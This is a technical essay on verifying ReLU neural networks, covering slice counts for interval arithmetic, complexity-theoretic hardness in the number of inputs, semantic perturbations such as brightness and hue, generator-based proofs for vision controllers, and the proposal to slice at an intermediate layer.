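For any slice, let W be the sum of the widths of its d input ranges. The computed range of s also has width W. Before any slicing, W is 2d. Interval arithmetic can prove the property on a slice in two situations.

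1. If s can have either sign in the slice, the computed bound is y ≥ −W, so the proof needs W to be below 1.25d. The first halving of an input reduces W by 1, from a width of 2 to a width of 1, and later halvings of the same input reduce it by less. Getting from 2d to below 1.25d therefore takes more than 0.75d cuts.
2. If s has only one sign in the slice, one of the two ReLUs is inactive and the computed bound is at least −d, so the proof succeeds. But the lower limit of s starts at −d, and a single cut raises it by at most 1. Raising it to zero takes at least d cuts, and so does lowering the upper limit from d to zero.

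Every slice at the end of the proof therefore comes from more than 0.75d successive cuts. Each cut splits one slice into two, so a proof in which every branch has at least m cuts ends with at least 2ᵐ slices. For d = 5, m is 4 and the minimum is 16 slices. For d = 784, m is 589 and the minimum is 2⁵⁸⁹, or about 10¹⁷⁷.

These minimums are exact. Halving any 589 of the 784 inputs brings W down to 979, below the limit of 980, so the other 195 inputs can stay whole. This takes 2¹⁹⁵ (about 5 × 10⁵⁸) times fewer slices than halving all 784, but the remaining 2⁵⁸⁹ are still far too many to check. ReluVal does no better, because its symbolic formulas give the same bound of −W as long as s can have either sign, and its check for monotonic inputs finds none.

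Cutting ranges somewhere other than the middle might lower the count, but not by enough to matter. W is below 1.25d in the first situation above. In the second, it is at most d, because s lies between 0 and d or between −d and 0. Either way, the average side of the slice is shorter than 1.25. For a given average side, a box has the largest volume when all its sides are equal, so any slice that interval arithmetic can settle has a volume of at most 1.25ᵈ. The whole domain has a volume of 2ᵈ, and covering it therefore takes at least 1.6ᵈ slices, wherever the cuts are. That is 11 slices for d = 5 and about 10¹⁶⁰ for d = 784.

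The threshold matters as much as the number of inputs. If the task were to prove y > −1.99d, the bound would have to improve by only 0.01d. For d = 784, that would take eight halvings, or 2⁸ = 256 slices. The exponent is roughly the improvement the bound needs divided by the improvement from each halving.

### What better bounds change

Interval arithmetic is a weak method, and a better one can make all of these slices unnecessary. As shown earlier, the triangle relaxation proves the running example without any slicing. Solving one linear program for each of the four combinations of phases of the example's two ReLUs would also prove it.

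Some image queries need very few slices despite having many inputs, because the bounds on the whole perturbation ball are already good enough or nearly so. Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on 5,000 randomly chosen MNIST images, allowing all 784 pixels to change by up to 5 (presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255). ReluVal proved 39.4% of the images robust.

When good bounds fall short, though, cutting the inputs has the same weakness as before. For a neuron that computes s on the full domain, l is −d and u is d, so the largest gap between the triangle and the ReLU, −lu/(u − l), is d/2. Halving one input's range either raises l to −d + 1 or lowers u to d − 1. The gap then shrinks by 11% for five inputs and by 0.06% for 784, almost the same as for plain intervals. A better relaxation reduces the improvement a proof needs, possibly to zero, but it does not make cutting one of 784 similar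 inputs more effective.

Whether input slicing can work on a particular image query depends on how far the bound on the whole ball is from the threshold and on whether a few inputs cause most of the looseness. We cannot infer either of these from the number of pixels.

### Neurons that boxes cannot settle

However small the slices are, most ReLUs never have a fixed phase in every slice, even with only two or five inputs. The network therefore never becomes linear in every slice.

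The boundary of a neuron is the set of inputs for which its ReLU receives exactly zero. With two inputs and the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2), the boundary is a slanted line across the square of possible inputs. If the neuron has a fixed phase throughout a rectangular slice, the slice lies on one side of the line and can touch it only at a corner. Finitely many slices have finitely many corners, which cannot cover the line. Since the slices together cover the whole square, at least one must have points on both sides of the line.

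The same argument works with more inputs. A slice on one side of the boundary can touch it only where the neuron's weighted sum reaches its minimum or maximum within the slice. At those points, every input with a nonzero weight is at one end of its range. If at least two inputs have nonzero weights, these points form a set of at most d − 2 dimensions. The boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so finitely many such sets cannot cover it. But if the neuron depends on only one input, its boundary is parallel to sides of the boxes, and one cut along it fixes the phase on both sides.

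In deeper layers the boundaries bend where earlier ReLUs change phase, but the argument still applies to any flat, slanted part of a boundary. Lahav and Katz found some ACAS Xu slices in which every ReLU was removable, but if even one such slanted boundary crosses the domain, no finite number of cuts could make this true of every slice.

This is a real limit when simplifying networks, but it matters less when proving properties, because a proof only needs the output bound to clear the threshold. When a verifier proves the running example by halving 589 inputs, both neurons remain unstable in every slice, yet interval arithmetic proves the property in all of them.

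### The number of inputs in complexity theory

All these counts assume a particular way of computing bounds. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses complexity theory to study how hard verification becomes for any exact method as the number of inputs d grows, with d as the parameter.

A simple verification algorithm divides the input space into cells where the network is linear and checks each cell with a linear program. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the neurons create n boundaries, and the number of cells grows like nᵈ. Each further hidden layer can divide every cell again, which gives on the order of nʰᵈ cells for h hidden layers. If d and h are fixed, this is polynomial in the size of the network, so having few inputs makes verification easier in theory. But this count is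 far too large to explain the practical success on ACAS Xu. With five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, it is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹ cells. Verifiers succeed there because one bound often settles an enormous number of cells together.

The algorithm becomes much slower as d grows, because d is in the exponent of n. A better algorithm might take F(d) · p(s) steps, where s is the network's size, F can grow arbitrarily fast, and p is a polynomial whose exponent does not depend on d. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if it has such an algorithm. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard in d, so this problem has no FPT algorithm unless the classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

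The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. Froese and colleagues build a network with k inputs, one for each colour. Its maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a group exists and at least 1 lower if it does not. A fast verifier for networks with few inputs would therefore solve this problem quickly when k is small, and researchers have long failed to find an FPT algorithm for it.

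Their query allows any real numbers as inputs, while image queries restrict inputs to a box, but the hardness result also applies to boxes. It holds even for networks without biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere in every box around zero, however small. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) also proves that verifying networks with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard on any input set with positive volume. A small perturbation ball doesn't make the worst case easier, because larger weights can compensate for its size.

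Suppose k, the number of pieces per input, depended only on the number of inputs d, and the work on each slice were polynomial in the size of the network. The total work would then be kᵈ times a polynomial, which would make slicing an FPT algorithm. The hardness result rules this out unless FPT = W[1], so if the work per slice stays polynomial, k must sometimes grow with the network too. The hardness applies to every exact method, including one that slices a hidden layer.

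Verification can still be hard with few inputs if the network can have any number of layers. Froese and colleagues show that finding a positive output is then NP-hard even with a single input.

They also concluded that the nʰᵈ algorithm is essentially the best possible, but this conclusion relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis is that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause holds if at least one of its three conditions on the variables does. The exponent in the running time of the new algorithms grows like n log log n/√(log n), slightly more slowly than n (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*).

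The W[1]-hardness does not depend on that hypothesis. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still considers FPT ≠ W[1] a sound assumption and recovers many older lower bounds from it. A stronger assumption is needed to show that the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d. Molter describes one candidate, proposed by Szeider. It concerns the problem of finding connected vertices in a k × k grid, one from each row. Trying every choice takes kᵏ steps, and Szeider hypothesizes that no algorithm has an exponent of a lower order. If this is true, Froese and colleagues' construction again shows that their simple algorithm is close to the best possible for networks with one hidden layer.

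Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a hypothesis from 1990, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2 to the power n⁰·⁹⁹ steps, or with any other fixed exponent below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict it. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with one input in [0, 1] for each variable and four ReLUs for each clause. If the formula has m clauses and the best assignment violates u of them, the network's maximum output is exactly (m − u)/3. Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot raise this maximum, because rounding every input to the nearer end never lowers the output. A verifier that can tell whether the output ever exceeds (m − 1)/3 therefore solves 3-SAT. Since the network has one input per variable, the 1990 hypothesis implies that the worst-case time for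 exact verification is almost exponential in the number of inputs, even with a single hidden layer.

Soltanalian showed that such networks remain hard to verify after random noise, with a standard deviation of 1/2048, is added to every weight and bias, so the hardness does not depend on precisely balanced weights. The construction starts from formulas in which either all clauses can hold together or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The gap between the two cases grows with m, so the noise changes the correct answer to the query with a probability of at most e^(−m/8). No exact verifier can therefore have a polynomial expected running time on all such noisy networks, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. The result concerns networks that an adversary designs before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard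 to verify.

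## Image problems in which only a few quantities vary

The slice counts above depend on how many inputs can vary independently of one another. In an image query, that number can be far smaller than the number of pixels. It is called the number of free dimensions. An MNIST perturbation ball has 784 free dimensions, one for each pixel. But if the allowed images are all the brighter and darker versions of one photograph, a single number determines every pixel, and the query has one free dimension. (A narrow first layer can also reduce the number of quantities that matter.)

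Suppose the d inputs in the running example must all equal a single quantity t in [−1, 1], and we cut the range of t at zero. In the lower half, s lies in [−d, 0], so a is inactive and interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −d. In the upper half, b is inactive and the bound is the same. Two slices therefore prove that y > −1.25d for any d, whereas 784 independent inputs needed 2⁵⁸⁹ slices when cut by halving.

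### Brightness and contrast

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, used this shortcut on photographs. Their verifier Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, normally splits on the phases of hidden neurons. For brightness changes, it instead halves every pixel's range at once. If brightness can change by up to ε in either direction, one slice lets every pixel rise by up to ε and the other lets every pixel fall by up to ε. The two slices cover every allowed image because a brightness change moves all pixels in the same direction. If pixels could vary independently, the slices would miss images in which some pixels rise and others fall.

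Contrast works similarly, except that a common factor multiplies every pixel. Halving the range of that factor also gives two slices, however large the image is.

Wang and colleagues tested Neurify on DAVE, a network that turns a photograph of the road into a steering angle. It has 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs. The property was that the steering direction stays within 30 degrees of its original value. They used ten random images, with a limit of one hour per query:

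| Allowed change | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel independently, by up to 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each pixel independently, by up to 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Each pixel independently, by up to 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brightness, by up to 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness, by up to 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Brightness, by up to 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast, factor from 0.99 to 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
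| Contrast, factor from 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Contrast, factor from 1 to 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The smaller brightness queries probably succeeded because slicing made the range of each pixel so small. Four rounds of halving cut a brightness range of ±10 into 16 boxes, and within each box a pixel varies by only ±0.625. Neurify could already prove half of the images safe when the pixels varied independently by ±1.

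At the larger ranges, a query can time out even with one free dimension. Seven rounds of halving would cut a range of ±70 into only 128 boxes of about the same size, yet four of the ten queries timed out. The obstacle was probably the work each box required, since 30,000 pixels could still vary independently within it.

The brightness property is also weaker than the property for independent pixels. Independent changes of up to 8 broke the steering property on all ten images, while brightness changes of up to 10 broke it on none. A proof about brightness is therefore useful for changes in a camera's exposure, but not for an attacker who can alter single pixels. It also doesn't cover a shadow across half of the road, which darkens only some of the pixels.

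### Hue, saturation and lightness

Putting a box around the allowed images also brings back the dependency problem. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.6, and a neuron subtracts the first from the second to detect an edge. Changing the image's brightness by up to 0.2 leaves the difference at 0.1. But in the box the pixels vary independently, so the difference can be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5.

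The remedy is an extra layer in front of the network. Its only input is the brightness change δ, and it computes each pixel as the original value plus δ. A verifier that keeps values as formulas then subtracts 0.5 + δ from 0.6 + δ and gets exactly 0.1. The combined network has one input, so ordinary input slicing applies.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, take this approach, which they credit to an earlier tool, Semantify-NN. They apply it to brightness, contrast, hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful the image is) and lightness. For images as large as 224 × 224 colour photographs, Semantify-NN's extra layer for the colour changes takes more than 60 GB of memory. Most of the layer's weights are zero, so Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen store only the nonzero ones.

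Their verifier, VeeP, chooses how wide to make each slice. A slice that is too wide wastes time on a failed proof, and one that is too narrow proves very little. VeeP works outwards from the original image and predicts two quantities from its previous attempts:

- The sensitivity is the lower bound on the correct label's score minus the highest upper bound on any other score. The proof succeeds if this is positive. VeeP models it as A + B·exp(Cδ), where δ is the width of the slice.
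- The velocity is the width proved per unit of time. VeeP models it as D·δ·exp(−Eδ), which peaks at δ = 1/E when E is positive.

VeeP fits the constants to its recent attempts and picks the width with the highest predicted velocity among those with positive predicted sensitivity. It then passes a slice of that width to an existing verifier, GPUPoly. A bad prediction wastes time but cannot make the result unsound, because VeeP counts a slice as proved only if GPUPoly proves it.

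Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measured success against the smallest feature change that a grid search found to fool the network, since no verifier can prove a range beyond it. With a limit of 90 minutes on one GPU for most queries, VeeP proved 96% of the range up to that change on average and took 29 minutes. Cutting the range into equal slices proved 73% in 62 minutes, and branch and bound proved 74% in 54 minutes. VeeP's weakest result was 78%, for hue on a network for large photographs.

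Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times faster than branch and bound and 10.2 times faster than equal slices. It took only 1.2 times as long as a hypothetical method that always uses the best next width.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also ran ten images through each of two larger networks, for three hours on eight GPUs. One, a version of AlexNet, has about 600,000 neurons and takes 150,528 inputs. On this network, VeeP proved 93% of the range for lightness, while branch and bound proved 3%. Slicing can therefore work on images far larger than MNIST digits if only one quantity varies, although poorly chosen slices can still use up all the available time.

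Adding a second free dimension steeply increases the computation time. The table shows the share of the range proved and the time taken, averaged over 50 images, for brightness alone and for brightness and contrast together.

| Network | Method | Brightness | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | VeeP | 100%, 0.5 min | 99%, 26.1 min |
| MNIST, convolutional | Branch and bound | 100%, 1.2 min | 98%, 35.2 min |
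| MNIST, fully connected | VeeP | 100%, 1.9 min | 94%, 54.5 min |
| MNIST, fully connected | Branch and bound | 100%, 11.5 min | 59%, 86.4 min |
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | VeeP | 100%, 7.9 min | 96%, 73.4 min |
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | Branch and bound | 100%, 32.1 min | 49%, 144.6 min |

The last column understates the increase for the CIFAR-10 network, because those queries ran on eight GPUs instead of one. VeeP supports at most two features at a time. Its guarantee is useful when the same scene is expected to reach the network with different colour settings, but it covers only the features in the query. A proof for hue and a separate proof for saturation don't cover an image in which both have changed.

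### Small patches

A patch query lets a small block of pixels take any values and fixes the rest of the image, so it has one free dimension per pixel in the block. This models a sticker or a speck of dirt at a known position. If the position is unknown, the verifier needs a query for each possible position, but the work for these queries adds instead of multiplying. A 3 × 3 patch has only 676 possible positions on an MNIST image.

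Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, studied patches on an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons. Their method goes further than a yes-or-no proof and describes the part of the allowed set that the network is certain to label correctly, as a union of regions with flat sides. They aimed to cover at least 75% of the correctly labelled images in the set. These are the results of their basic method:

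| Allowed change | Free dimensions | Regions | Share covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch in the centre | 9 | 1 | 100% | 2.6 s |
| 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 16 | 678 | 38% | 456 s |
| 7 × 7 patch in a corner | 49 | 7 | 84% | 6 s |
| 8 × 7 patch in a corner | 56 | 956 | 3% | 489 s |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.06 | 784 | 2 | 100% | 3.2 s |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of free dimensions. A patch of 49 pixels in a corner was much easier to verify than a patch of 16 in the centre. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels influence the output more and so leave more neurons unstable. Changing all 784 pixels slightly was easier still, because the initial bounds were almost good enough.

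Zhang and colleagues split on the phases of hidden neurons in these tests, so the results do not show how input slicing would perform. Halving each pixel's range once gives 512 slices for a 3 × 3 patch, which is manageable, but about 6 × 10¹⁴ for a 7 × 7 patch. Input slicing is therefore practical for a patch only if the patch is very small, or if a few of its pixels account for most of the looseness in the bounds.

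### Placing an image generator before the network

Brightness and patches start from one particular image. A user of a control system usually wants a proof about every image that the camera might take in a given situation, and such a set is hard to define in terms of pixels. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use a second neural network to define it. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who proposed intermediate-layer slicing with Lahav.)

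Katz and colleagues use the example of a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using a wing-mounted camera. It receives greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels, so it has 128 inputs. The aircraft's state consists of two numbers, its distance from the centre line and its heading angle. They trained a generator to produce the camera's image of the runway for a given state. The generator was part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones and the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. The generator also takes two latent variables as inputs, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

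They then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs, the two state variables and the two latent variables, and its 128 pixels have become a hidden layer. The proof has three steps:

1. Cut the range of each state variable into 128 parts, which gives 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angles over all the states in the cell and all the latent values. Branch and bound does this by slicing the inputs of the combined network further.
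3. Use the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could enter next, and repeat.

Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

The proof covers only images the generator can produce. To estimate what the proof misses, Katz and colleagues took each of the 10,000 training images and used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce. The test exposed a defect in one of their generators, which produced only images from between the centre-line dashes. But the test cannot detect a kind of image that is also missing from the training data, which came from a flight simulator and a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

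A generator can also produce images that no camera would take. Katz and colleagues found artefacts near the ends of the latent ranges, so they cut the ranges from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8]. As future work, they proposed combining the generator with small independent changes to the pixels. This would cover more images, but it would also bring back all 128 free dimensions.

Rounding each step's result outwards to whole cells adds states that the aircraft cannot reach, and this looseness builds up over many steps. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced it by chaining several copies of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one large network. On the taxiing problem, the earlier method's final set of states was 175% larger than theirs.

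Chaining steps adds free dimensions, because the latent variables can take new values at every step. Five steps of the taxiing problem have two state variables and ten latent variables, for a total of 12 free dimensions, compared with four for a single step.

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must brake before it hits an obstacle. The state is again only two numbers, the car's distance and speed, and a 100 × 100 grid divides them into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels, their method left 38% of the cells unresolved.

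Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, resolved all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about six GPU-minutes per cell on average. Having few free dimensions limits the number of slices but not the work on each one, since every slice has to pass through the generator and the controller, and the proof covers up to 238 time steps.

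For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting. This makes the guarantee easier to interpret, since a range of latent values corresponds to a range of conditions. The latent values may change at every step, so the proof even covers flickering light. They resolved over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, and nearly all of the rest had not yet been analysed. They also had to replace part of the original controller with a simpler network that is easier to verify.

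Their generator imitates the camera better than the earlier GAN, scoring 0.823 to the GAN's 0.489 on new colour frames by a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. But those frames came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues note that there is no formal guarantee that the generator matches the camera it replaces.

This kind of proof is useful while engineers are designing a system. It checks every state and every modelled condition, which simulation cannot do, and the failures it finds are specific cases that engineers can try in a simulator. Certifying the real vehicle also requires separate evidence that the generator covers the images the camera will capture.

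### Slicing only some of the inputs

A verifier can also let every input vary and slice only a few of them. This keeps the full guarantee, but the bounds may improve very little.

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) uses this approach to explain a network's decisions. It defines an explanation as a set of input features that is sufficient for the decision and includes no unnecessary ones. If a network approves a loan, for example, the explanation might be that the applicant has a job and a good repayment record, whatever their age and income. To find such a set, the method starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. A feature stays free if a solver proves that the decision cannot change, so the number of free dimensions grows as the method proceeds.

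Like Lahav and Katz, Queiroz and colleagues simplify the network separately on each slice, which can leave the solver fewer cases to check. They halve the ranges of at most three features, giving at most eight slices, because each additional feature doubles the number of slices.

They tested this on five tables of data with 9 to 25 features, not on images, and used networks with 16 neurons per layer. The results for four hidden layers were mixed:

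| Data | Features | Time without slicing | Time with three features sliced | Neurons with a fixed phase, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-Statlog | 13 | 3,318 s | 1,974 s | 3% → 4.75% |
| Australian | 14 | 6,156 s | 3,867 s | 1% → 23.38% |
| Glass | 9 | 218 s | 171 s | 1% → 2% |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 463 s | 626 s | 1% → 1.5% |
| Auto | 25 | 387 s | 460 s | 0% → 0% |

The largest saving was 40%, on Heart-Statlog. With only two hidden layers, slicing made every case slower because the overhead exceeded the time saved. Even with four layers, three cuts gave no speedup on the two datasets with the most features. This fits the earlier calculation that one cut achieves less when there are more inputs. But five datasets are too few to separate this effect from other differences in the data, and Queiroz and colleagues picked the features to slice at random. They suggest that choosing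 features based on the data and the network might work better.

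## The proposal to slice at an intermediate layer

Lahav and Katz suggested leaving the pixels whole and slicing the values of a hidden layer instead. The suggestion takes up one paragraph of their paper. It starts with a layer Lk that has fewer neurons than the network has inputs. The part of the network up to Lk is the prefix, and the part after it is the suffix. A developer cuts the possible values of Lk into slices, makes a copy of the suffix for each slice, and simplifies each copy for the values in its slice. The program then processes an input in three steps:

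1. Run the prefix as usual, which gives the values at Lk.
2. Find the slice that contains these values.
3. Run the simplified suffix for that slice.

Lahav and Katz speculated that this could work better than input slicing if Lk has a "moderate size", and left the idea for future work. They did not say what size counts as moderate or where to cut the ranges. They put a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU in separate layers, so Lk could hold either. If it holds weighted sums, cutting a neuron's range at zero fixes the phase of the ReLU that follows.

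In *Network Simplification*, the slides for their conference talk, Lahav and Katz call the idea "mid-network slicing". They list it as one of two possible remedies for networks with many inputs. The other is to slice the input space more intelligently.

No later paper appears to have tested the proposal. By early 2026, Scopus listed 14 citations of the paper by Lahav and Katz. Two papers that cite it, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* and *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), are about other subjects. Research on the pruning half of their work has continued. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) removes ReLU neurons with a fixed phase before verification, which makes α,β-CROWN and other verifiers faster.

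### Faster evaluation and proof

The proposal is about running a network faster. Using it to prove properties is a further step, with stricter requirements.

At run time, the program has already computed the exact values at Lk, so it needs a simplified suffix only for the slice that contains them. If there is no simplified suffix for that slice, it can run the original suffix. A developer could therefore prepare simplified suffixes only for the slices that inputs often land in. A proof, however, has to cover every value that the allowed inputs can produce at Lk, including values that no test image has produced.

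Gopinath, Converse and colleagues tried something close to the run-time version two years before the proposal, in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They recorded which neurons in a hidden layer were positive and which were zero, and trained decision trees to find patterns associated with a particular label. A pattern requires some neurons to be positive and others to be zero, and leaves the rest unrestricted. Each pattern is in effect a coarse slice of the layer, and its simplified suffix is a single fixed label. If an image matches a pattern, the program returns that label immediately. Otherwise, it runs the rest of the network.

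The proposal was tested on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and an accuracy of 99.43%. At the first pooling layer, which has 4,608 neurons, the patterns cut running time by 22% but lowered accuracy to 99.03%, or 97 errors per 10,000 images instead of 57. At the second pooling layer, both the time saved and the loss of accuracy were smaller, because less of the network was left to skip.

The method can handle such a wide layer because each pattern restricts only some of the neurons and the patterns together don't have to match every image. In this test, Gopinath and colleagues kept the patterns that passed a 98% accuracy threshold on 5,000 validation images, but did not prove them correct. Formally verified patterns would not reduce the accuracy at all, but verifying them takes a lot of computation.

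Gopinath and colleagues also used a pattern at layer 5 to prove that an ACAS Xu network advises "clear of conflict" for every input in a certain region. They proved that every input in the region produces the pattern, and that the pattern always leads to that advice. They had to restrict 48 of the layer's 50 neurons for the second proof to succeed. The two proofs took seven minutes in total, while a direct proof with Reluplex took 31.

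One slice was enough here because it contained every value the region could produce at that layer. For two other properties, Gopinath and colleagues found no single pattern that covered all the sample inputs in the region, so they had to divide the proof into many cases.

### The number of slices

Cutting the range of each of m neurons into k pieces gives kᵐ slices, just as it would for m inputs. Halving each range gives 1,024 slices for 10 neurons, about a million for 20 and about 10¹⁵ for 50. The 32,768 slices that Lahav and Katz used for ACAS Xu would be enough to halve the ranges of 15 neurons, or to cut the ranges of five neurons into eight pieces each.

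The table shows how this applies to networks that Wu et al. and Wang et al. used to test their verifiers. The last column is calculated assuming one halving per neuron in the first hidden layer.

| Network | Inputs | Neurons in first hidden layer | Slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, six layers of 50 | 5 | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| MNIST, ten layers of 10 | 784 | 10 | 1,024 |
| MNIST, ten or twenty layers of 20 | 784 | 20 | 1 million |
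| MNIST, two layers of 24 | 784 | 24 | 17 million |
| MNIST, two layers of 50 | 784 | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| MNIST, two layers of 512 | 784 | 512 | 10¹⁵⁴ |
| MNIST, convolutional | 784 | 3,136 | 10⁹⁴⁴ |
| DAVE, convolutional | 30,000 | 9,600 | 10²⁸⁹⁰ |

On ACAS Xu, slicing at an intermediate layer increases the number of slices instead of reducing it. Halving all five inputs once gives 32 slices, while halving all the neurons in any hidden layer once gives about 10¹⁵.

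Slicing at an intermediate layer looks most promising for the MNIST network with layers of 10, where it would also be easy to test. Halving the range of each of the 10 neurons in a layer gives 1,024 slices. The suffix has 90 ReLU neurons, so finding two bounds for each of them in every slice takes about 184,000 queries, less than 1% of the number for the ACAS Xu experiment. However, this grid is coarse. Cutting each range into eight pieces, as Lahav and Katz did for the ACAS Xu inputs, would give about a billion slices.

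Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, tend to have wide early layers. A convolutional layer applies small filters at many positions in the image, and each filter produces its own grid of neurons. The convolutional MNIST network has 16 filters, each with a 14 × 14 grid, so its first layer has four times as many neurons as the image has pixels. The last hidden layer, with 100 neurons, is the only one with fewer neurons than the image has pixels. Halving the range of each of those 100 neurons once gives about 10³⁰ slices.

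Some convolutional networks are much smaller. One that Wu and colleagues tested, which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, takes 2,048 pixels as input and has only 128 ReLUs in total. But slicing at a layer with even 64 neurons would produce 2⁶⁴ slices, or about 10¹⁹.

The same obstacle arises when researchers analyse hidden layers for other purposes. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the high dimension of a region at a hidden layer can make any computation impractical, so it divides the region into features that each involve few dimensions and treats the features independently.

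Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, split the ranges of hidden neurons to find which inputs lead to a given output. Their work does not test the proposal, because their networks use polynomials instead of ReLUs and they keep the input box and the whole network in the problem. They point out that halving every neuron's range in a 400-neuron network could produce 2⁴⁰⁰ pieces. To avoid this, they estimate which splits would tighten the bounds most, and nest the splits when they split several neurons together.

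With nesting, the program divides the range of one neuron into a low, a central and a high piece, then divides only the central piece by the next neuron, and so on. For p neurons, this gives at most 2p + 1 pieces instead of 3ᵖ. With 20 neurons, that is 41 pieces instead of 3.5 billion. Intermediate-layer slicing could also use nesting, but many of the pieces restrict only a few neurons, so the bounds on those pieces may stay loose.

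### The case for a narrow first layer

The best argument for the proposal applies to networks with a narrow first hidden layer. Each neuron in that layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and the pixels affect the rest of the network only through these sums. If the layer has m neurons, a query has at most m free dimensions, however many pixels the image has. A first layer of 10 neurons reduces an MNIST image to 10 numbers, and any two images with the same 10 numbers get the same label.

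The running example is an extreme case because its d independent inputs affect the output only through their sum s, so m is 1. If we slice at s, a single cut at zero leaves one of the two ReLUs inactive in each slice. Two slices are therefore enough to prove the property for any number of inputs, whereas halving input ranges took 2⁵⁸⁹ slices for 784 inputs.

Slicing at an intermediate layer helps because a cut in a neuron's own range can halve that range, while halving the range of one pixel among hundreds barely narrows it. The cut at s = 0 also follows the neuron's slanted boundary in the input space, which boxes of pixel values cannot do.

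Neurons that are inactive for every allowed input reduce the number of slices further, because their output is always zero and has no range to divide. If 30 neurons in a layer of 50 are always inactive, halving the range of each of the other 20 gives about a million slices instead of about 10¹⁵. Neurons that are always active don't help in the same way, because their outputs still vary.

This reduction is probably more useful for robustness proofs than for fast evaluation. Wang and colleagues observe that in most networks, only a small proportion of ReLUs can change phase over a given input range, and a robustness proof covers only a small range, the perturbation ball. A program that speeds up a classifier has to accept any image, and few neurons are likely to stay inactive over the whole domain. In the ACAS Xu networks, 4% of neurons do, an average of two in each layer of 50. Leaving those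 two uncut still gives 2⁴⁸ slices, about 3 × 10¹⁴.

A developer could also leave some of the varying neurons uncut, just as a verifier can leave some pixels uncut. The number of slices then depends only on the neurons the developer cuts, but the suffixes will usually be harder to simplify. Some slices may be unreachable, meaning no allowed input produces the values in them, so the program never needs a suffix for them at run time.

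### How much time slicing could save

A narrow first layer keeps the number of slices down, but it also leaves little computation to save. The program has to run the whole prefix before it can select a suffix, so the method never simplifies the prefix. In a network that takes images as input, the first layer often accounts for most of the computation because it processes every pixel.

In the MNIST network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons, the first layer needs 784 × 24 = 18,816 multiplications, the second 576 and the output layer 240. Slicing at the first hidden layer can therefore save at most 816 of the 19,632 multiplications, or about 4%. If the suffix reduces to a linear function, that function still takes 240 multiplications, so the saving is about 3%.

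Input slicing does not have this limit. If every neuron in this network had a fixed phase in some slice of the inputs, the whole network would reduce there to a linear function of the pixels, with 7,840 multiplications. The program could use that function immediately, because the pixels determine the slice. With intermediate-layer slicing, the program must do 18,816 multiplications before it can determine which slice applies.

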